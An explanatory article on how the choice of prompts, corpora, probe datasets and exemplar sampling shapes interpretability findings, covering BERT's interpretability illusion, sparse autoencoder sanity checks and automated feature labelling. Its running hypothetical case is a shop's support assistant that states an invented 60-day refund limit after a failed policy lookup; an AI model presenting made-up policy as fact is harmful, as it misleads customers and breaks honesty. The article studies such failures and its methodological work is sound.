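# How the choice of prompts and datasets shapes the mechanism found when investigating an AI failure

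## From a reported failure to a proposed mechanism: where inputs are chosen

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers try to identify which internal quantities carry which information and which of them cause a given behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts mechanistic interpretability with behavioural testing, which examines only a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers mostly use interpretability methods to learn about models in general, but an investigator can also use them on a single failure, for example to examine what happened inside a model when it gave somebody a false answer.

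Nearly all the methods need the model to be running on some text. The weights, the numbers that training fixed, stay the same from one prompt to the next, but the signals that pass through the network exist only for a particular input. So somebody has to pick the input. In an investigation this happens at five points:

1. which logged conversations stand for the incident
2. which edits to try on a failing prompt, and how much of its original surroundings to rebuild
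3. which example texts to read when naming a part of the model
4. which labelled dataset and list of concepts to use when testing what information the model holds
5. which prompts and contrast prompts to use when tracing a cause through the network

Two investigators who pick differently can come back with different explanations of the same model.

### An invented refund policy

In a hypothetical case, an online furniture shop runs a support assistant on a language model. The shop gives the model a system prompt (standing instructions that come before every conversation) and a tool that looks up the shop's written policies. A customer asks whether they can return a desk lamp they bought 40 days ago and never unpacked. The assistant answers that the shop refunds unused items within 60 days, but the real limit is 30. The shop refuses the refund, the customer complains, and an investigator has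 to find out why the assistant made up a policy.

The log shows that the policy lookup returned an error just before the reply, which may have contributed to the failure. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe a similar case, in which a support agent gives generic advice whenever usage limits keep it from reading a customer's order history. They sort causes into system factors (training, the system prompt), contextual factors (a broken tool, an unclear request) and what they call cognitive errors, such as overlooking or misreading an input. The failed lookup is a contextual factor, but it doesn't yet explain why the model produced a number when it could have replied that it couldn't find the policy.

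One conversation is weak evidence, so the investigator looks for more. They search the logs for "refund" and find 40 conversations in which the assistant misstated the policy. The search misses customers who wrote "money back" and any conversations the shop has deleted. Starting from complaints instead would also miss customers who believed the false answer and never came back. The 40 conversations become the *incident prompt set*, the inputs that represent the incident for the rest of the investigation, so their peculiarities affect every later step.

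### Making it fail again

Next the investigator tries to reproduce the failure. According to Ezell and colleagues, this can require the complete inputs, the exact model version, the state of the tools, and settings such as the temperature (how random the choice of each word is) and the random seed. If the investigator skips most of that and pastes the customer's question into a bare chat window, there is no system prompt or failed lookup, and the model may sensibly reply that return rules differ from shop to shop. Or it may give a wrong number for some other reason, which is worse, because the investigator can then reliably reproduce a failure that isn't the one the customer met. *Environment fidelity* is how closely a reproduction matches the tools, instructions, history and serving system of the deployment.

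After reproducing the failure, the investigator edits the input. They might delete the error message to test whether the error matters, or swap the lamp for a sofa to test whether the product does. Each edit tests a cause that somebody already suspected. If the system prompt line "always give the customer a definite answer" contributes to the failure, an investigator who edits only the customer's message will never find that out.

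Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, but Ezell and colleagues caution that this written reasoning does not always match the reasoning that produced the output. This is why investigators look for the cause of a failure in the network itself.

### Neurons, features and the texts that name them

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For example, one version of Meta's Llama splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool that lets non-experts run experiments of this kind. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the numbers, partly by drawing on earlier tokens. The list at one layer and one token position is an *activation*. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its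 vocabulary as a possible continuation. The system picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

Barez and colleagues point out that most methods for tracing a computation explain the choice of a single token. An investigator therefore has to narrow "The assistant invented a refund policy" to something like "The model gave '60' a higher probability than '30' after the words 'refunds unused items within'."

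A *neuron* is one coordinate of an activation, a single number in the list. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, and the meaning of one neuron in Google's language model BERT seemed to change with the texts that researchers looked at. Researchers therefore often work instead with a *feature*, a direction in the space of activations that they treat as carrying one meaning. A direction is a set of fixed proportions across many neurons. For example, with only two neurons, a feature could be the direction (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (3, 4) has a strength of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 along it. An activation of (4, −3) has a strength of 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0, so the feature is absent even though both neurons are far from zero.

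Nobody knows the useful directions in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

Here *h* is the activation, each *d* is a feature direction, and each *z* is the strength of that feature, with nearly all the strengths at zero for any given token. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activation and penalises the use of many features at once. An ordinary autoencoder passes its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains that the middle layer of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is instead much wider than the layers of the model under study. The SAE learns from activations on some body of text, so its dictionary of features reflects a choice of inputs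 made before the investigator uses it.

The output is a set of numbered directions without names. Suppose one of them, feature 4817, is strong just before the "60". To name it, the investigator searches a *reference corpus* (a large body of text) for passages that activate it strongly, and reads them. Each passage is an *exemplar*, an input used as evidence of what the feature responds to. Barez and colleagues describe an automated version, in which one language model reads strongly activating texts and proposes a label, and a second model uses only the label to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new texts. More accurate predictions give the label a higher score.

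Suppose that the reference corpus consists of web pages from shops. The exemplars are all about returns, so the label comes out as "refund periods", which seems to partly explain the incident. A broader corpus might add library loans, visa stays and the shelf life of medicines, and the label would become "time limits". New texts from the same shop pages wouldn't expose the mistake, because "refund periods" predicts the feature's activity well on those pages. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, treat any such label as a hypothesis. They rate it as weakly supported when it rests only on selected activating examples, and better supported when it also predicts the response to unseen texts, including ones that should not activate the feature. The strongest support comes from deliberate counterexamples and near misses, such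 as a visa deadline in this case.

### Probes and their datasets

The investigator may also want to know whether the network still held the information that the lookup had failed when it wrote "60". One way to test this is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from the model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) gives the standard account of the method. The investigator collects a few hundred conversations, labels each one "lookup failed" or "lookup succeeded", records the activations and trains the probe on most of them. If the probe then classifies the remaining conversations correctly, the activations contain something that separates the two groups.

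What a probe detects depends on the *probe dataset*, the labelled examples used to train it. If every failed lookup in the dataset contains the word "error", the probe may have learned to detect the word. It would then miss a tool failure that returns an empty page. The choice of concepts also matters, because a probe can only find concepts that someone has labelled. An investigator with labels only for failed lookups, angry customers and product types could not discover that the model was representing a competitor's return policy.

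Whatever the dataset, a probe tests what information a network represents, not whether the network uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) insist on this distinction in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. The network may accurately represent the failed lookup even if no later layer uses that information to produce the number.

### Swapping activations between two runs

To test whether a model uses a piece of information, the investigator has to intervene in the model's computation. *Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes. In a common example, which Lincroft and colleagues also use, the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The investigator saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt as a baseline.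 The investigator then runs the Colosseum prompt again, this time overwriting one activation with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", the saved activation carried enough information about the landmark to change the answer.

In the refund case, one prompt is the failing conversation. The other is a *contrast prompt*, which lacks the behaviour or the cue under study. Here it is the same conversation with a successful lookup that returns the 30-day rule. The investigator measures the model's lean as its score for "60" minus its score for "30". If the lean is 4 in the failing run and falls to 1 after the investigator copies in one activation from the contrast run, the swap has an effect of 3.

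*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of copying. Copying activations from the contrast run into the failing run shows which ones are necessary for the failure, because replacing them prevents it. Copying from the failing run into the contrast run shows which ones are enough to cause the failure in a conversation that would otherwise have gone well. The two directions can identify different activations. If two parts of the network each supply the "60", replacing either one alone may change nothing, although either would be enough to cause the failure.

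The influence of the contrast prompt is easier to overlook, and probably larger. Patching can only detect what differs between the two runs, since copying over an identical activation does nothing. If the contrast is a successful lookup, the parts that stand out are the ones that handle the lookup result. If the investigator instead keeps the failed lookup and removes the "definite answer" line from the system prompt, the parts that handle that instruction stand out. A contrast prompt about opening hours would differ in almost everything, so the result would mostly reflect the topic. None of these experiments is wrong, but each answers a different question, and an investigator who reports only "the components responsible for the invented policy" leaves out which question the experiment answered.

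### From single swaps to a circuit

A *circuit* is a subset of the model's components and connections that, according to the investigator, carries out the behaviour. The components are often attention heads, which move information between token positions, and the blocks between them, which process each position separately. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that what counts as a circuit depends on how the researcher represents the network, selects connections and measures success.

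It also depends on the prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. A researcher has a task in mind and uses a dataset of examples in place of a formal definition. An algorithm scores every connection for its importance on each example, averages the scores over the whole dataset, and keeps the smallest set of top-ranked connections that performs the task well enough. The averaging treats all the examples as instances of one computation. If the 40 refund conversations went wrong in two different ways, the procedure would still return one circuit.

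"Well enough" refers to *faithfulness*, which is how much of the full model's behaviour on a particular set of prompts remains when the investigator replaces or removes everything outside the circuit. Suppose the full model leans towards "60" by 4 points. The lean is −1 when all activations are replaced with those from the contrast run, and 3 when only the circuit is left intact. The circuit has recovered 4 of the 5 points between the extremes, so its faithfulness is 0.8, about the level researchers usually aim for. The score can go above 1, if the circuit alone leans further than the full model, and it can drop below 0.

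### What a finding is true of

The investigator's explanation is now that when the policy lookup fails, a small circuit supplies a return period typical of shops in the training data, and the model presents it as this shop's own. Even if the experiments were careful and this explanation holds for all 40 conversations, it can still be false of the model in general. If the question is about warranties or the message is in German, the model might use quite different components to invent a policy after a failed lookup. Barez and colleagues list this among the standard pitfalls, since a circuit that suffices on the test examples may miss edge cases, backup pathways and variations that depend on context.

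The proposed mechanism can also fail to explain most of the incidents. Suppose the assistant misstated a policy in 1,000 conversations last year, and in 700 of those the lookup worked but returned an outdated page. The mechanism for failed lookups is real, and might even hold for every failed lookup in every language, but it doesn't explain those 700 conversations. If the shop fixes only the failed lookups, it will keep getting complaints about answers based on outdated pages.

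These two errors are independent. A mechanism that works only for short English questions about lamps is a very narrow fact about the model, but it would cover every incident at a shop that sells only lamps and whose customers all write short English questions. Better patching experiments help with claims about the model, but claims about the incidents also depend on how the 40 conversations were selected from the logs, which the investigator can't learn by studying the network.

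### Measuring how far two answers differ

Suppose a second investigator repeats the work with different prompts and finds a different circuit. A common first way to compare the two is the *Jaccard overlap*, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in both sets combined. If one circuit has the connections A, B and C and the other has B, C and D, they share two of four distinct connections, so the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0.

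The score is lower than you might expect, given that each of these circuits contains two thirds of the other. It also doesn't show how the circuits differ. A circuit of A, B and C also scores 0.5 against a circuit of A, B, C, D, E and F (three shared parts out of six), even though the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. And because the score only counts parts, it doesn't show whether the connections that the two circuits don't share have different functions.

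## Why one BERT neuron seemed to have several meanings

The worry that a label depends on the reference corpus comes largely from one neuron in BERT, a model Google released in 2018. BERT reads a whole sentence at once instead of continuing a text as a chatbot does, and other programs use its activations for tasks such as matching similar questions. That neuron, number 221, is one of the 768 that make up each final-layer activation in the standard small version.

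Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected the sentences that gave neuron 221 its highest values. The top questions from the website Quora asked about song titles, the top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels showed a third pattern. Someone who saw only the Quora questions would probably have called it a song neuron, and would have had good examples to support that label.

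A reader who has seen the examples can nearly always invent a common thread, such as the fact that Wikipedia articles about songs often give release dates. A thread like this is evidence of what the neuron represents only if it predicts which new sentences activate the neuron.

The paper's name for the effect is an *interpretability illusion*, a clear and convincing reading of a model component that fails on other data.

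### The experiment

The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT, which puts a special marker in front of every sentence. For each sentence, they recorded the marker's final activation, a list of numbers *h* that people often treat as a summary of the whole sentence. They then ranked the sentences in each corpus by *h · v*, the strength of *h* along a chosen direction *v*. For neuron 221, *v* has a 1 in position 221 and zeros everywhere else, so *h · v* is just the neuron's value. A random direction has random numbers in every position. Because the same score works for both, the researchers could compare neurons with directions that nobody had reason to think were special.

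For each direction, the researchers kept the ten highest-scoring sentences in a corpus. The corpora averaged about 156,000 sentences, so a label was based on fewer than one sentence in 15,000.

Two annotators read sets of ten sentences and looked for a pattern in each, without knowing where a set came from. They found a pattern in 80% of the 25 sets of top sentences for neurons, 82% of the 33 sets of top sentences for random directions, and 14% of the 29 sets of sentences picked at random.

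Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. If the 80% rate held in every corpus, the annotators would have found a pattern for a given neuron in about 3.2 of the four on average, so they only occasionally saw the same pattern twice.

These samples are small. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of how networks pack many features into few neurons, points out that the paper reports no confidence intervals. Wilson's formula, a standard way to put a margin of error on a percentage, gives 95% intervals of about 61–91% for neurons, 66–91% for random directions and 5–31% for random sets. The formula assumes that the sets are independent, which is probably not quite true. The gap between top sentences and random sentences is clear. The true percentage could be higher for either neurons or random directions, and a real difference of ten points or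 more could have gone unnoticed.

### Random directions looked just as meaningful

Without the random directions, neuron 221 would most obviously seem *polysemantic*, meaning that it represents several things. The song label would then be incomplete, and an investigator could complete it by adding dates and whatever pattern appeared in the novels.

The random directions make this much harder to defend. Training did not single them out, and they barely resemble any particular direction it might have. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one (1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles) is typically around 1/√768, or 0.04. Yet people found patterns in the top sentences for random directions as often as in those for neurons.

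So an investigator who finds a pattern in a direction learns almost nothing about whether that direction matters in the model. Suppose the investigator starts with even odds that the direction is a real unit of the model. If real units show a pattern 80% of the time and random directions show one 82% of the time, seeing a pattern multiplies those odds by 0.80/0.82, or about 0.98, which leaves them almost unchanged.

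A test that can't tell neurons from random directions can't show that neurons are meaningless. It also doesn't explain why neurons look polysemantic. One possibility is that the model has more features than neurons, so features have to share them. Another is that the model has enough neurons, but its features don't line up with single neurons. For example, features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) are at right angles and don't interfere with each other, but both raise the first neuron's activation. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model, and patterns among top sentences are weak evidence for any explanation.

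### Three causes

The 14% rate for random sets shows that top sentences do tend to have something in common, and that the annotators weren't simply imagining it. Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes for the illusion.

The first reason is that datasets are idiosyncratic. Quora contains questions, while novels contain a lot of dialogue and description. Each corpus covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences, and the corpora occupy separable regions of BERT's activation space. The Quora sentence that most strongly activates a neuron, or any other direction, has to be a Quora question, even if a line of dialogue would activate it more.

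The second cause is local semantic coherence. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar activations, so they form clusters. If one cluster extends furthest along a direction, it supplies most of the top ten sentences, which therefore resemble each other. This happens whether or not the model uses the direction.

The third explanation is annotator error. Annotators saw themes in 4 of the 29 random sets, even though the sentences were unrelated. Such errors are a problem for anyone labelling thousands of neurons by hand, but they are far too rare to explain the 80% rate.

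The illusion seems to depend on both of the first two causes. Local coherence gives almost any direction a readable label, and the separation between corpora makes that label change when the investigator moves to another corpus.

### A worked example with two neurons

The geometry is easier to see in an invented model with only two neurons. An investigator has two corpora, a question forum and an encyclopedia, and each contains three kinds of sentence. Suppose there are a few hundred sentences of each kind, all close to the position listed for that kind in the table. The last two columns give the scores on neuron 1, which is the first coordinate, and on an arbitrary direction, (0.6, 0.8).

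| Corpus | Kind of sentence | Position | Neuron 1 | Direction (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | asks about a song title | (4, 5) | 4 | 6.4 |
| Forum | asks about cooking | (2, 7) | 2 | 6.8 |
| Forum | asks about careers | (1, 4) | 1 | 3.8 |
| Encyclopedia | opens with a date | (3, −4) | 3 | −1.4 |
| Encyclopedia | describes a battle | (2, −6) | 2 | −3.6 |
| Encyclopedia | describes an animal | (1, −2) | 1 | −1.0 |

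In the forum corpus, the ten sentences that score highest on neuron 1 are all questions about song titles, while in the encyclopedia the top ten all begin with dates. Both groups score high, but they are far from each other because the two corpora differ on the second coordinate, which doesn't affect neuron 1.

The arbitrary direction's top sentences are just as consistent within each dataset. Those from the forum are all about cooking (0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.8) and those from the encyclopedia are all about animals, so an annotator would give the direction two labels.

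Pooling the two corpora wouldn't help much. Hundreds of song questions score near 4, so they would fill the top ten and the date sentences, which score 3, would never appear. The investigator would end up with one label and believe they had checked it on a broad corpus. To see the second pattern, they would have to rank each corpus separately or read further down the list.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

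Some directions might still carry a single meaning everywhere, and Bolukbasi and colleagues separate three cases:

- A *global* concept holds across datasets. Sentences further along the direction have more of the concept, whichever corpus they come from.
- A *dataset-level* concept holds throughout one dataset but not in others.
- A *local* concept holds only in one neighbourhood, such as the cluster that happens to supply the top ten sentences.

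In the two-neuron example, the forum sentences run from careers at 1 through cooking at 2 to song titles at 4. The cooking questions are no more musical than the careers questions, so "song titles" is only a local concept, and someone who used the label to predict the neuron's value on ordinary forum questions would do badly. It would be a dataset-level concept if forum questions became steadily more musical along the whole range, and a global one if encyclopedia sentences did too.

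The researchers couldn't separate these cases by reading ten top sentences, because the top sentences would share a theme in all three. They needed a test that covered more of the range and didn't depend on anyone's judgement, so they used word frequencies. If a direction carries a concept, words related to that concept should become more or less common as the score changes. They found such relationships far more often within single datasets than across several at once. The rate was 1.9% when the relationship had to hold in all four datasets.

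The test probably misses some global directions because it uses word counts as a rough proxy for concepts. No single word tracks the concept "sentences that express regret", for example. The paper reports tentative evidence that global directions exist, but it also shows that a direction isn't necessarily global just because its top sentences in one corpus look alike.

A dataset-level concept may be good enough for an investigator. A label that holds across all of the furniture shop's conversations can help explain the shop's incidents even if it fails on novels. A local concept is less useful because it may describe a few extreme conversations and none of the failing ones. The failing conversations might well activate the neuron only moderately, in which case the top ten would not include them.

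### How far the BERT result reaches

The study covers one model, which is small by 2026 standards. It focuses on the final layer, though the researchers saw similar results in quick looks at layers 2 and 7. The annotators judged 87 sets of sentences in all, which is few for a claim about neurons in general.

The choice of activation may matter more. Every result comes from the activation at the marker in front of the sentence. BERT's training used that position mainly to judge whether one passage follows another, so it may well reflect the kind of text (forum question, encyclopedia entry, fiction) more strongly than its content. That would exaggerate the separation between corpora. Neurons that respond to single words in the middle of a sentence could behave differently.

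The researchers also never changed neuron 221 to see how BERT's output would change, so their results can't show what BERT uses it for. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes, testing a label on a second corpus can show that it fits only the first, but not what the model uses the neuron for.

### Neurons with a fixed output

One reply is that some neurons escape the illusion because of what they do to the output. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, study *next-token neurons* in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of models that do continue a text. When a next-token neuron is active, it pushes the model towards one particular word. The researchers find these neurons from the weights, with no corpus at all. Each neuron *i* has a list of output weights, which it adds to the running activation when it fires, and each token *t* in the vocabulary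 has its own list of numbers, *e*. A neuron's score is its best match with any token:

$$s_i = \max_t \; (w_i \cdot e_t)$$

They took the 40 highest-scoring neurons from each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large. They argue that such neurons are likely to behave consistently across contexts because each one's weights tie it to a token.

They also argue from the variety of their prompts, which they drew from the Pile, a public collection of code, books, academic papers and other text. They kept the 20 prompts that activated each neuron most, and report how many sources those prompts came from for 50 pairs of a neuron and an attention head. The prompts came from more than one source for every pair, and from three to five sources for 37 of the pairs.

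This argument suggests the illusion is less likely, but it doesn't test for it. The BERT study ranked its sources separately and compared the labels, which Neo and colleagues didn't do. They acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in certain contexts, and that they didn't look at neurons' activations outside their highest range. The two-neuron example shows how a pooled top ten can hide a second pattern.

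Their own results also suggest that a neuron's effect on the output can stay the same across datasets while the description of what activates it changes. One neuron in GPT-2 Large promotes the word "number". One attention head activates it in rankings, such as "peaked at number one", while a different head activates it for identifiers, such as a passport number. The neuron would seem to respond to rankings in a reference corpus of pop charts and to identifiers in a corpus of application forms, but "promotes the word 'number'" would be correct for both. So the reply seems right about what these neurons do to the output, but it mostly leaves open what activates them.

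It also covers only some neurons. When the researchers repeated the procedure with random neurons from the same late layers, the explanations were less useful for predicting behaviour. In the refund case, a next-token neuron for "60" could help explain how the number got into the answer, but the investigator would still need to find out what activated it.

### Inputs without a corpus

Researchers can avoid problems caused by the corpus by computing an input that activates a neuron as strongly as possible, instead of searching a corpus for one. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) do this in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*. Researchers had already used this method on image models, where the result is a picture people can look at.

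The method starts from a random one-token input. It computes which small change to the input would raise the neuron's value, makes that change, and repeats this 5,000 times while BERT's weights stay fixed. The input can be any mixture of the 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary, so it doesn't have to be a real word.

Baeumel and colleagues did this for 924 neurons, about a tenth of those in each of BERT's 12 layers, and compared each computed input with the real word that activated the neuron most. The computed inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best real words averaged 1.3, about 3% as much. The computed inputs also weren't close to any real word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12 to the nearest one. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit".

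The researchers conclude that words are poor interpretations of single neurons in BERT. Words worked better for groups of neurons. For each of 100 words, the researchers found the 250 neurons that the word activated most strongly relative to each neuron's maximum, then computed an input for the whole group. In 67% of cases, the word nearest to that input was the original word. With groups of ten neurons, this almost never happened. The procedure looks circular, as the researchers acknowledge, because the word picks the neurons that are then supposed to recover it. Still, the failure with ten neurons shows that success wasn't automatic.

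It is less clear how much this applies to neuron 221. The experiments used single-token inputs, so they don't test patterns like the ones Bolukbasi's annotators saw, such as song-title questions, which are whole sentences. The researchers also raise a less interesting explanation for the 3% figure, which is that the computed inputs may be *adversarial*, meaning that they exploit a quirk in some part of the space that real text never reaches. Image researchers had the same problem and usually add constraints that keep the computed picture looking natural. For text, a similar constraint would pull the input back towards real words, but somebody would have to decide which words count as natural, so the result would again depend on a choice of data.

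The more practical problem for an investigator is that no customer can type such an input. It may show what a neuron responds to most in principle, but the neuron was responding to an ordinary sentence when the assistant invented its refund policy.

### Later tests on larger models

Since 2021, much of this work has moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers hoped would have cleaner meanings. An SAE has an *encoder*, which computes how strongly each feature responds to an activation, and a *decoder*, which holds the feature directions used to rebuild the activation. The closest modern counterpart to the random directions comes from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026). Using Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder was fixed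 at random values or kept close to them.

They scored each feature with the kind of automated labelling that Barez and colleagues describe. They used up to 15 passages to write each label and tested it on 100 new ones, half of which activated the feature, so guessing would get 50% right. This is a stricter test than asking whether ten sentences have something in common.

Features from one type of ordinary SAE scored 0.90 on average. When the researchers forced every decoder direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, the average was 0.88. These constrained features were still far from random, so the similar scores do not repeat the BERT result. The limit allows a direction to have a learned part up to 0.6 times its own length, and the encoder was free to learn as usual.

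The version with a random encoder is closer to the original experiment, because a random direction determines which passages activate a feature, apart from a threshold that the SAE still learns. Only about 30% of those features scored above 0.7, so random directions did clearly worse than trained features on this stricter test, whereas the BERT annotators had seen no difference. But an SAE has tens of thousands of features, so 30% still means thousands of convincing descriptions, which is a problem for anyone who treats a good label as proof.

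*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports on SAEs trained normally on a language model with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing about songs or dates, yet its SAE features can get interpretability scores surprisingly similar to those from a trained model. Some of what makes a feature readable must therefore come from regularities in the text itself, much as local coherence did in BERT.

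Neither of these experiments compares labels across corpora, which was the other half of the original finding. *NeuronScope* (2026) returns to individual neurons, in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, using both chat logs and web pages. It counts the distinct concepts each neuron responds to, but it pools the two sources first, so the count can't show whether a neuron's meaning differs between them. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored SAE features from two models on four corpora separately, and found that a feature's score on one corpus was a poor guide to its score on another.

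## How example sampling changes automatic labels for features

A sparse autoencoder can have more than 100,000 features, so nobody can read exemplars for all of them. Researchers leave most of the reading to language models, and a program setting determines which exemplars the models read. The result still depends on the corpus, as it did for neuron 221, but also on the rule for picking passages from it.

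Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the labelling pipeline, which works in three steps:

1. Search a reference corpus. They ran the model under study over 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public collection of text for training language models, and recorded where each feature was active.
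2. Pick exemplars and write a label. For each feature, a second model (Llama 3.1 70B) read 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and wrote a short description.
3. Score the label. A scoring model read the label and a mixture of passages, 100 that activate the feature and 100 that don't, and had to tell them apart.

Labeling a million features costs about $200. The pipeline samples passages once to write each label and again to test it, and both samples affect the score.

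### Top examples or the whole range

Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of picking the 40 exemplars. They took the passages with the highest activations, took a random sample of all passages that activate the feature, or sorted those passages by activation strength, split them into ten equal groups, and took the same number from each group.

Labels based only on the examples that activate a feature most strongly tend to be narrow. For one feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B, the label from these top examples was about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range of activation strengths also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, so the feature seems to respond to a string of letters as much as to a meaning. The narrow label correctly sorted 74% of the test passages, and the broader label based on the whole range correctly sorted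 93%.

Sampling the whole range can also fail. Another feature's top examples were clearly about food, often leftovers, and the labelling model used them to write a label that sorted 89% of passages correctly. Given randomly sampled examples, the model missed the pattern and wrote a vague label about words that come before or after prepositions and articles. That label sorted 54% correctly, barely better than guessing.

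The three sampling rules scored similarly on average. The median score on the passage-sorting test was 0.74 for random and decile sampling and 0.72 for top examples. On a second test, which measures whether the right tokens are marked, random sampling scored 0.76, decile sampling 0.77 and top examples 0.73. A third test, which measures how similar the label is to each passage, slightly favoured top examples. The test passages came equally from all ten deciles, which suits labels written from the whole range. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test on top passages alone would not have revealed the weakness of the narrow labels.

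Neither rule is right for every purpose. For a failure investigation, it probably makes sense to check how strongly the feature was active in the failing conversation and to read exemplars where it was about as active.

The reference corpus also determines which features get a label at all. In an SAE with 131,000 features, 15% were never active in the RedPajama sample, compared with 1% in the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data. Active features had similar median scores on both corpora (0.74 and 0.76 on the passage-sorting test), and Paulo and colleagues concluded that the choice of corpus didn't matter much. However, the medians could be similar even if different features score well on each corpus.

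### Labelling pipelines in 2026

Newer pipelines mostly add ways to check a label. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a labeller, a model that writes labels directly from a feature's direction. The labeller first learns to imitate labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. It then proposes several labels for a feature, and another model writes texts to fit each one. He and colleagues run those texts through the model under study and train the labeller to prefer the labels whose texts activate the feature most.

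Testing a label with a text written to fit it catches labels that sound plausible but are too vague. Neuronpedia's default label for one Gemma feature was about coding syntax and web development, and a text written to fit it didn't activate the feature at all. The new label mentioned the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and its text reached an activation of 135.5. The listed maximum for that feature was 80.6, so the corpus search had evidently missed some of the feature's strongest inputs.

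The method is less likely to catch labels that are too narrow, because only the highest activation counts towards the reward. For example, a label about protective buffers would score well because texts about buffers activate the feature. The feature also activates on texts about Buffy, but nobody would write one to test that label.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses three language models to label each feature and three metrics to score the labels. A person then judges a small selection of features, and a classifier extends those judgements to the rest, 16,384 in the case study. The system separates faults in the SAE, such as a feature with no coherent pattern, from faults in the label, such as a missed topic or word ending. Agreement between the three models is useful evidence, but if they all read the same unrepresentative examples, they may well agree on a narrow label.

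Researchers still use the older rule. Van der Ben and colleagues (2026) take the ten highest-activating passages as their standard, then measure how much the scores depend on choices like that one.

### Scoring the same features again

Van der Ben and colleagues used SAEs for two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B. They aimed for about 250 features per experiment and scored the labels in four ways:

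- *Simulation* asks a model to predict from the label how strongly the feature responds, and correlates the predictions with the real activations. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- *Detection* asks which passages activate the feature, and 0.5 is chance.
- *Fuzzing* asks whether the marked tokens within a passage are the right ones, and again 0.5 is chance.
- *Purity* measures whether the passages with the highest activations are the ones that express the labelled concept.

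One experiment labelled and scored the same features on four corpora: the Pile (which both SAEs were trained on), C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia, and code from GitHub. Another used only the Pile and made five random draws per feature, each of ten passages from the 100 that activated the feature most. The model, SAE and corpus stayed the same across draws.

They summarise the results with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

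$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance measures how much features differ from each other. The second measures how much a single feature's score changes from one draw or corpus to the next. If they are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. Van der Ben and colleagues call that good and anything below 0.5 poor. The estimated ICC can fall slightly below zero when two scores for one feature are no more alike than scores for two different features.

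| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Draw | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Wording of the label | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Wording of the label | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

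All 16 values for corpus and draw are poor. The last two rows are a control in which the researchers only paraphrased each label and kept the test passages fixed. Simulation and detection scores hardly changed, so these tests can be reliable when the examples stay the same.

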